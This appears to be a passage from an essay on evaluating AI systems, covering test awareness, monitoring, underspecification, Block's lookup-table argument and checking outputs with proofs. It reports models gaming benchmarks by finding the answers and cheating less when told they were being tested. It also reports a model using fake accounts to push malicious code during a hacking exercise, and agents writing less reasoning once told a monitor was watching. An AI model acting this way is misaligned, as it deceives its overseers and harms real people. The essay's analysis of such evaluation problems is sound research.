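Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Models can sometimes also identify the specific test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and then exploited the test by obtaining the answers.

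The 96% figure is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in one, or how often it acted differently as a result. Anthropic's guidance allows its Claude models to mention that they may be in a test, but advises them to behave as if the consequences could be real.

Anthropic has tried to measure how awareness of being tested influences a model's behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results in the company's report on Mythos 5.2. A judge scored transcripts of automated audits on a scale of 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5,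 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The objection is a good one. A model that words a refusal more carefully because it suspects a test could count towards the 43%, and so could a model that refrains from sabotage for the same reason. Someone trying to predict behaviour in use would need to know which of these had happened, and how often.

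An experiment can measure the effect directly by adding a sign of testing, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the system's behaviour with and without it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

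peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The large effect also comes from a single environment and a single added line, which the researcher picked as the most "telling" change from earlier work. Another of peralice's observations points the same way, however. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a whole set of such tempting environments, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Its low rate on the tempting environments may therefore overstate how honest it is elsewhere.

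These experiments probably don't capture the whole effect. A model may already suspect a test before anyone adds the line, in which case the experiments compare suspicion with certainty. The difference between certainty and no suspicion could be larger, and measuring it would require a test that the model mistakes for real use.

### When models behave worse in tests

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an AI agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models they studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a system will behave better under test, as the Volkswagen cars did.

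Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the aim moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between behaviour in tests and in use was also largest in the models that most often stated the test's aim incorrectly. A model might, for instance, mistake a test of whether it respects a restriction for a test of whether it can finish the job.

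This result may be compatible with the large effect of one sentence on Fable 5.2, because the model in that experiment was also told that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at the aim. Hsu and Arnesen's models may also have already suspected a test so often that being told about it added little. In either case, a tester can't correct a score for evaluation awareness by always adjusting it in the same direction.

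A system can do harm because it holds a mistaken belief about a test. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

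*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. What a model writes about being in a test is therefore not always a reliable explanation of its behaviour.

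Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. The incident supports this recommendation, because the model acted on that belief when it was false. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the rate of bad behaviour may be higher in a test than in use. A tester can take the behaviour seriously as something the system can do without assuming that it will be equally frequent elsewhere.

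Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of exercise. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising the test. The scores alone can't settle this, because either cause would lead to fewer attacks.

### Realistic tests

The most direct response is to remove the signs that distinguish a test from real use. If nothing distinguishes them, $a$ falls to 0.5 in the bound above and the system has to behave the same way in both. Testers can check their progress by training a classifier to separate test cases from real ones. If it succeeds, signs remain, but failure doesn't prove they are gone, because a better classifier or the system itself might still detect some.

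Removing one sign of a test can also leave others. When Ofria randomised his inputs, organisms could no longer rely on recognising the test, but his procedure still tested each mutant only once. Some tests are deliberately unusual. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations far more common than they are in actual use, so a capable system that meets one emergency after another has good reason to suspect a test.

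Realism can also make a test dangerous. The open internet connection made AISI's exercise more like real work, but it also let the model reach real people. Anthropic notes that such a connection was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. For the most harmful actions, a tester can't offer the system a real opportunity and has to rely on a convincing imitation.

Developers can instead try to make the system less sensitive to whatever signs remain. Santos-Grueiro trained models so that signs of testing were harder to recover from the parts of the network that affect decisions. This reduced failures in three artificial cases without a measurable loss in usefulness. However, in some cases the signs remained detectable inside the model, and in others the failures disappeared and then returned as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such training makes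 it harder for a system to behave differently when tested but can't guarantee that it won't. A black-box tester also can't use this training, or any check that involves looking inside the system.

### Tests drawn from real use

A tester can take situations from records of what users have asked and what agents have encountered, instead of inventing them. The tester removes private details, gives the new system a record up to some point and judges what it does next. These tests contain fewer signs of being artificial, and they follow the operational profile at the time of the records.

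The method works best for single replies. If an agent takes a different action from the one in the record, the record won't contain the response to it. The tester then has to simulate the files, websites or people involved, and the simulation can introduce new signs of a test. Records of long tasks also contain the earlier system's actions, which the new system might not have taken. And users may ask a more capable system to do things they never asked of the old one.

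Measuring the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use also requires records from use. Hsu and Arnesen measured it this way, and OpenAI has started to track it directly. If a system fails in 1% of tests and 2% of comparable cases in use, a tester needs about 2,300 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test oracle also has to work the same way for both sets, which is difficult if testers know the right response in their own scenarios but have to work it out afterwards for real ones.

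### Monitoring after release

Checking a system while people use it deals with the problem most directly, as it did for Ofria and for the researchers who drove Volkswagens on the road. In the example based on Srivastava's theorem, where the unsafe system fails on half of the inputs in use, five random cases from real use have a 97% chance of including a failure. Reaching the same chance with the original tests would take about 350,000 of them.

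If reviewers select cases at random after the system has acted, it can't have behaved differently in the cases they selected. If they find no failures in 3,000 cases, this supports an upper bound of one failure per thousand cases in real use during that period, provided that they can recognise a failure. The system may have information that reviews take place, but it has the same information in the cases nobody reviews.

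AI companies often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says effective monitoring can detect problems such as mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, but warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Monitoring can also change the evidence it relies on. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

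Monitoring after release finds failures only once they have happened. An operator can reduce the harm by starting with a few users and expanding gradually, as in the proposals for driverless cars, but a system that can tell a limited release from a full one could change its behaviour again. Someone also has to do the monitoring. Volkswagen had been selling the affected diesel cars in the United States for about seven years when the Environmental Protection Agency made its accusation.

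## Can two systems give the same outputs and still differ in ways that matter?

Suppose three programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. The first loops through the numbers and adds each to a running total. The second uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which gives the same answer in a single step. The third looks up the answer in a table of the first 1,000 sums. A tester who tries every $n$ up to 1,000 can't tell the programs apart by their outputs, even though none of them changes its behaviour when tested.

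Three questions are easy to confuse here. For two systems $f$ and $g$, a set of test inputs $T$ and the set $X$ of all possible inputs, they are:

- Do the outputs match on the test, so that $f(x)=g(x)$ for every $x$ in $T$?
- Do the outputs match on all inputs, so that $f(x)=g(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$?
- Do the systems work the same way inside?

The loop and the table match on the test, but the table has no answer for 1,001. The loop and the formula match on all inputs but work differently inside. For someone who only needs sums, that difference affects only the speed, but it matters to someone who wants to add up squares instead. Squaring each number before adding it works in the loop, but squaring $n$ in the formula gives $n^2(n^2+1)/2$, which is 45 for $n=3$, when the right answer is 14.

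### Equal scores and different models

Trained models often match on a test but differ on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways.

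One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. In the early days, the number of infected people grows roughly as

$$I(t) \approx I_0\, e^{(\beta-\gamma)t},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of people each infected person infects per day and $\gamma$ is the daily recovery rate. Early case counts reveal the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 fit the same early data as rates of 0.6 and 0.4. With the first pair, the model predicts a peak at which about 30% of the population is infected at once. With the second, it predicts about 6%. More early data of the same kind won't settle which pair is right.

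D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks for images, language and medical records. They trained groups of models on the same data with the same settings and varied only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The image classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Models that detect eye disease diverged on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Neither the training nor the ordinary test favoured one way of handling such pictures over another, so how a model handled them depended on the seed.

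Later work has traced such differences to their causes inside a network. Gatmiry and colleagues, for example, found two methods in their equally accurate sorting networks. Systems with equal scores don't always differ greatly, however. When Recht and colleagues retested image classifiers on new photographs, the classifiers kept almost the same ranking. Underspecification seems to matter most when new inputs are unlike any covered in training or testing, so a tester who expects such inputs has to include them in the test.

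### Two networks that produce the same skull

Even testing a system on every input may not show how it works inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each generate a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour, so the image shows the network's output for every input at that resolution.

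One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. The site showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more as parents, and software altered and combined the networks that generated them to make the next generation. The networks started small and occasionally gained new parts. Users could publish an image, and others could continue from it. Users arrived at a picture of a skull through this process, which had no fixed goal.

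Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to produce the same skull:

1. They rewrote the evolved network in the regular layers that ordinary training methods expect, without altering what it computes.
2. They took a network with the same layered structure and gave it new random weights.
3. They trained it for 100,000 steps by gradient descent, the usual training method, on all 65,536 pixels of the skull.
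4. They drew a picture of each internal unit's activity across all pixel positions, so that they could see how each network built up its output.

The two skulls look identical, but the pictures of the internal units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patterns, and the two sides of the face become symmetric only in the final output.

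The researchers next changed one weight at a time to see how the image changed. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye appear to wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke the symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas changing a weight in the trained one often affected the stem, body and colour together.

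Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

The trained network might be well organised in a way these pictures don't show, with its features spread across many units. To test this, the researchers used a standard statistical method to recombine each layer's activity into new features, but the result looked only slightly tidier. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and the evolved skull still varied sensibly while the trained one did not. Networks trained with a more common type of unit were also disorganised. These checks make such hidden organisation unlikely, though they can't rule out every way of combining the units.

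### How far does the skull result generalise?

The experiment proves that two networks can produce the same image and be organised very differently. It is much weaker evidence about what gradient descent does in general, because it covers three images and one type of small network. The researchers also chose which weight changes to highlight, although they published the full set. They present the work as a position paper and say they don't mean to blame every use of gradient descent.

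The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, because the Picbreeder network, unlike the trained one, had human selectors, a gradually growing structure and no fixed target. An earlier study by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the target matters. When they used the same evolutionary method to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed goals, without human selection, the networks needed more units and connections than the originals. The skull's ancestors, by contrast, became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and later networks inherited the symmetry.

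The trained network also learned from only one picture, and it was scored on whether its pixels were correct, not on how well it was organised internally. For a network that had to produce a thousand different skulls, learning symmetry once might be easier than learning each side of each skull separately. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible but have not tested it.

Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, give a second small example, using networks that classify images. They used evolutionary search to find useful patterns of activity for a network's intermediate layers, then trained a network to reproduce those patterns. Its accuracy on three standard datasets was similar but not identical to that of an ordinarily trained network, and its internal activity developed differently during training. However, the network needed extra layers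 to learn the patterns, and the comparison doesn't show that either kind of network is easier to modify.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd inconsistencies. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. That suggests it did not use one general method for addition. Its successor GPT-4 got such questions right, but as the researchers point out, it could have learned either a single method or enough separate ones to cover every case they tried.

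Kumar and colleagues also cite some direct evidence from an analysis of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. The network kept track of the board partly through narrow rules, each of which applied to one move when particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Fractured organisation therefore isn't confined to networks that output pictures, but nobody can infer from the skull image how common it is in today's largest models.

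### Block's table of conversations

If two systems produce the same picture, an internal difference between them matters mainly to someone who wants to change the picture. Philosophers have argued about whether such a difference could also decide whether a system is intelligent. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the best-known argument that it could.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass Turing's imitation game with a limit of one hour. Its programmers consider everything a judge could type first and store a sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and continue until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and outputs the stored reply.

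This machine would do as well as Aunt Bertha because it has a reply for every conversation the judge could have chosen. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. If he is right, there could be two systems that would behave the same way in every situation, even though only one of them is intelligent.

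Whether a table-lookup program can pass the Turing test depends on how the test is run. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the program works only if the conversation has a fixed time limit and the judges can't compare notes. If they could, two judges who typed the same things might notice that they had received identical replies. The table must also store the timing of each reply, because a person would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

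### Shieber's reply

The table would have to be enormous. If a judge could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be $10^{150}$ possible sequences of 50 remarks, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real judge would have more remarks to choose from, so the number would be larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation that a table for 50 exchanges would have about $10^{22{,}278}$ entries.

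Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, turned this size into an argument that a judge can rule out such a table by talking to the machine. The term "interactive proof" comes from computer science and means an exchange of messages that convinces a checker of something with only a small, known chance of error. His argument has four steps:

1. The judge holds $k$ conversations, chosen at random from all the possible ones. If the machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three quarters of these $k$ is below $e^{-k/16}$. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.
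2. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible conversations, including those nobody tried. If it works by looking up replies, it must have stored replies for all of them.
3. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about $2^n$ different conversations of $n$ characters. Storing replies for only half of them shortens the longest manageable conversation by just one character.
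4. The part of the universe that could affect the machine can store at most about $10^{200}$ bits, on a very generous estimate. Since $2^{670}$ is more than $10^{200}$, a table can't cover conversations of about 670 characters. That is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

The result hardly depends on the physics. If the storage estimate were too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, the judge would need about 4,000 characters, which take four minutes to say. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the time needed to fetch a reply, since a table that filled the universe would be useless if an answer took years to reach the judge. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the resulting limit as a few seconds of conversation.

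The argument depends on how the judge chooses questions. A builder who can predict the questions needs only a small table, like the stored answers in the fake compiler that Zhao and colleagues describe. Human judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations, so the exact error rates in the first step don't apply to them. But if a judge can ask about anything and follow up on the answers, the builder of a pure lookup table has no hope of predicting the questions.

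### What Block's defenders can answer

Shieber agrees with Block that the table is conceivable, and therefore that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only that this counterexample fails in practice. His argument also assumes that the machine's storage is limited. This assumption is extremely weak, but it concerns what is inside the machine and doesn't come from its outputs.

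A defender of Block can say that the size of the universe is irrelevant. If the table would lack intelligence in a larger universe, then intelligence involves more than giving the right replies, even where nobody can build the table. This seems right as a point about what the word "intelligence" means, but it gives a judge in the real world no reason to suspect that a successful machine is a table.

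The defender can also try to shrink the table. If a judge introduces himself as Pradeep and later asks for his name, a pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A program that stores the name and inserts it later needs only one. Block suggested that enough such tricks might make the machine physically possible. McDermott replies that nobody has found a short list of tricks that would work, and that making the program small enough would require serious work on language, knowledge and reasoning. After that work, it would be much harder to call the program trivial.

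Ruling out the table doesn't rule out every unintelligent way of passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Shieber describes a six-line program that passes two simultaneous tests by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge has a sensible conversation with a person, and the program needs almost no storage. Preventing the machine from communicating with anyone else would defeat this program, but a judge can't tell from the conversation whether the machine is isolated. Shieber's argument rules out memorisation but leaves open how a machine that doesn't memorise produces its replies.

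### The functionalist answer

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. On this view the material doesn't matter, so a computer could have beliefs if its states were related in the right way. On a version that counts only inputs and outputs, Block's table would have a mind. Functionalists who also count the relations between internal states can agree with Block that the table has no mind, and still deny that a mind needs a biological brain.

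McDermott uses functionalist reasoning to defend the table itself. Suppose researchers had a computer model of a person's mind and we were willing to credit it with thoughts. Software could in principle convert the model into a table by applying rules that preserve its outputs, much as programs already replace slow calculations with stored results. The table would then be a faster version of the model, and McDermott thinks it should get credit for the same thoughts. He concludes that we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

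This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the table is obviously mindless because lookup is simple. It is less convincing as an argument that the table has a mind, because a conversion can preserve every output while removing the states that a functionalist cares about. For example, converting the loop that adds whole numbers into a table removes the running total, although every stored sum is correct. Someone who thinks the loop adds because it keeps a running total has no reason to say that the table adds.

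### Sifakis on lying and not knowing

The same dispute affects current claims about AI systems. Sifakis distinguishes behavioural properties, which a tester can assess from inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which concern what a system knows and how it decides. He argues that outputs alone generally can't establish cognitive properties.

His example is an agent that asserts that the Earth is flat. It may be lying, or it may not know any better. He writes the condition for dishonesty as

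$$\text{says}(x,p)\ \land\ \text{knows}(x,\neg p),$$

which means that agent $x$ asserts $p$ while its own store of knowledge represents $p$ as false. The output reveals the first half of the condition. The second half requires access to what the agent knows, or a justified inference about it. The same applies to a car that drives through a red light, which may have ignored a rule it knew or may never have learned it.

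A tester can often find evidence of dishonesty without looking inside a system. If a sales chatbot tells customers that a phone is waterproof but tells engineers that it isn't, it probably has the right information and gives customers the wrong answer. But a fractured system could produce the same pattern without lying. GPT-3 added up pencils correctly and chickens incorrectly, and nobody would call that dishonest. Asking more questions can make one explanation more likely, but the remaining doubt is about how the system produces its answers.

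As a remedy, Sifakis proposes building agents with an explicit store of goals, rules and knowledge that a tester can examine. His definition fits such agents well but is harder to apply to a neural network, where no part is labelled as knowledge. He accepts that current systems often lack the structure his method needs.

A functionalist can accept much of this. If knowing something consists in how internal states are related, a tester needs evidence about those relations, and outputs are only part of that evidence. The disagreement is about whether knowing requires anything beyond those relations. Sifakis thinks that human values depend on biological needs and social life, and that punishing a machine doesn't mean what punishing a person means. This is a strong reason to hold people responsible for what their machines do, but it doesn't show that a machine with the right internal organisation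 would fail to understand a rule.

### When can the inside be ignored?

A buyer who wants to print the skull at the tested size can use either network, because the buyer cares only about the pixels, a test can cover all of them, and nobody is going to alter the network. A system with too many inputs to test them all can also be used, whether or not it is fractured, as long as it meets the conditions of the zero-failure bound.

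Under new conditions, however, the tester has to extrapolate. Sifakis notes that engineers often test a self-driving car in difficult situations and assume that it can handle easier ones. For example, they expect a car that copes with a busy junction to cope with the same junction when there are fewer cars. This is reasonable if the system applies the same understanding in both cases. But in simulations, AI drivers have handled complex situations and failed in simpler ones, so passing a test at a busy junction may not show that a car can handle a quieter one.

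Two networks with the same outputs may also differ in how easily they learn new things. Kumar and colleagues expect a fractured network to learn less easily, because small changes to its weights destroy regularities it already has. This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it. They changed single weights or moved groups of weights in random directions, while training moves weights in a direction that reduces the error. A direct test would be to train both skull networks to produce a new face and compare how much training each needed.

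Two networks that draw the same skull may also respond differently to repair. If each feature has its own control, a small change might remove a blemish from one side of the skull. In an entangled network, the same repair might also alter the jaw. This is only a nuisance for the skull, because the owner can compare all 65,536 pixels before and after. The owner of a language model can't compare every possible answer, so a repair may change behaviour that nobody thinks to test again.

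## When can each output be checked instead of the system?

The owner of a language model can't check every answer it might give, but a user often needs only one answer at a time. If a system factors 8,051 into 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. The user doesn't need to know how often the system is right, how it was built or what it does when nobody is testing it.

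Checking each answer avoids several difficulties of testing the system. Nobody has to estimate an operational profile, because the check runs on the inputs the system receives in use. A system can't benefit from detecting a test if every answer gets the same check. The check also remains valid if the system was selected from many candidates. If a developer tries a million systems and only one finds the factors of 8,051, those factors are still correct. But checking one answer gives the user very little information about the next, and if the check fails, the user has no answer.

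### A sorted list, a matrix product and a proof

A short program can fully check a sorted list. It goes through the output once to test the order, then compares how often each number occurs in the input and in the output. The second test would have caught GenProg's empty list. If both tests pass, the list is correct, provided the checking program has no mistakes.

Other checks leave a small, known chance of error. Suppose a system multiplies two large square tables of numbers, the matrices $A$ and $B$, and returns $C$. Doing the multiplication again would take about a billion small multiplications if each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check:

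1. Choose a list $r$ of 1,000 random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply $B$ by $r$, then multiply $A$ by the result.
3. Multiply $C$ by $r$ and compare, to see whether $A(Br) = Cr$.

Each round takes at most three million multiplications. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. To see why, let $D = AB - C$. If the product is wrong, $D$ has an entry $d$ that isn't zero, say in row $i$ and column $j$. Row $i$ of $Dr$ then equals

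$$d\,r_j + s,$$

where $s$ depends only on the other entries of $r$. This can be zero for $r_j = 0$ or for $r_j = 1$, but not for both, so the coin toss that sets $r_j$ exposes the error at least half the time. After twenty rounds, a wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing.

The chance of error comes from the checker's own coin tosses, so it holds for every wrong product, including one designed by a saboteur who doesn't know $r$ in advance. The zero-failure bound, by contrast, needs an assumption about which inputs the system will receive. Selection still raises the risk of error. If a search submits a million wrong products, the chance that at least one passes twenty rounds can be as high as 61%. Forty rounds reduce it to about one in a million.

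A formal proof makes it possible to check a claim completely even when it covers infinitely many cases. Its author writes every step in a language precise enough for a program to confirm that the step follows from the rules. In Lean, a widely used system for writing such proofs, this program is called the kernel. *Prediction* (2025), a blog post on software verification, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again.

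### Checkers that question the program

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition of a program checker. Let $P$ be a program that someone claims computes a function $f$. The checker receives an input $x$ and a number $k$ that sets the level of confidence, and it may run $P$ on $x$ and on any other inputs it chooses. For every program $P$ that always halts, it must meet two conditions:

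- If $P$ is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.
- If $P$ is wrong on $x$, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.

If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong elsewhere, the checker may output either "correct" or "buggy". So "correct" is evidence about this one answer, while "buggy" is evidence of a fault somewhere in the program. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take less time than solving the problem, not counting the time spent running $P$. Otherwise a second program for the same task would qualify as a checker, and it might contain the same mistakes.

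One example is a program $P$ that decides whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. If $P$ outputs "same", the checker runs $P$ on further inputs to work out which point corresponds to which, then confirms the match line by line.

If $P$ answers "different", the checker has no match to confirm, so it uses another test. It tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles the names of its points, and asks $P$ whether the result is the same as the first network. If the networks really are different, a correct program can always tell which one the checker picked. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about the coin toss, so $P$ gives the answer that matches the checker's pick only half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong "different" is again less than one in a million.

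### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by producing a certificate with each answer. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and two colleagues surveyed the idea in 2011. For an input $x$, the algorithm returns an answer $y$ and a certificate $w$, and a simple checker $C$ examines all three. The checker has to satisfy

$$C(x,y,w) = \text{accept} \implies y \text{ is an acceptable output for } x.$$

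The faulty route program gave the distance between A and D as 11 kilometres in one direction and 7 in the other. The roads on the map are A–B (2 km), B–D (9 km), A–C (3 km) and C–D (4 km). Comparing the two answers couldn't establish that 7 was right. A certifying program would return the route A–C–D and a number for each town: 0 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 7 for D.

The checker adds up the road lengths along the route and gets 7 kilometres. It then confirms that no road joins two towns whose numbers differ by more than the road's length. The number is 0 at A and 7 at D, and no road raises it by more than its own length, so no route from A to D can be shorter than 7 kilometres. The checker examines each road once and never searches for a route.

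If the checker accepts, the answer is right, however the program found it, but a rejection may mean only that the certificate is wrong. This method works only if the builder has written the program to produce certificates. A buyer with an ordinary black box can still use a checker of Blum and Kannan's kind if one exists for the task.

### AI-written proofs in Lean

Formal proofs used to take people years to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, about 60,000 lines long, as a landmark. In 2026 Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude wrote in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2.

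Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been working on his own Lean proof, confirmed the result. In his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's entire mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores. That is slow for a check, but reviewers of Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem spent two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a serious gap. Buzzard says the Lean proof taught mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, since he was already 99.9% sure of it. He thinks the proof is important because of what it shows about checking newer research.

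OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to have settled a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from that paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. It has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

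### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The team started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed arbitrary data to a library while the tester watches for crashes. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

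For each program, Claude proved a statement of this form:

$$\forall x:\quad |x| < 64\text{ MB} \implies \text{the program exits normally on input } x.$$

Exiting normally means the program doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own built-in checks. The number of inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could try them all. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs. They total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

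The guarantee applies to the compiled program in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip, a fixed amount of memory and the Linux operating system. The model runs one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time. It leaves out faulty hardware and code that the program loads while running. The proof doesn't cover the same library on a phone with a different chip and several threads, though the result is still encouraging. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the output is right, so a program that reads a document and always returns "invalid" would satisfy it.

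Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzz tests had missed, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code. It couldn't find proofs for some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those programs too.

In this project, Claude could remain a black box because Rocq's kernel checked its proof without any information about Claude. The libraries had to be open to inspection because the proof covered every instruction in the compiled program.

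### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. In Buzzard's example, someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the code would compile. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake.

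A statement that is accidentally too easy causes more trouble. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version for even numbers from 6. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $6 - 20 = 0$. The misleading statement in effect requires two primes whose sum leaves zero when the target is subtracted from it, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every target. All six kernels in an online checking service correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, although it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 targets Karazoupis examined, the pair gives the right sum only for 6.

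People make such mistakes by accident too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, lists the same two traps, zero and subtraction, along with missing brackets and missing assumptions. In a benchmark for theorem-proving systems, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems that nobody could prove as written. Others were easier than the originals because someone had left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption.

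Long definitions make these errors harder to spot. Axiom, an AI company, has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. His view is reasonable for a theorem that lists every possible case, because a wrong entry would probably make the list incomplete and the statement false. But a proof is much weaker evidence against errors that make a statement easier to prove.

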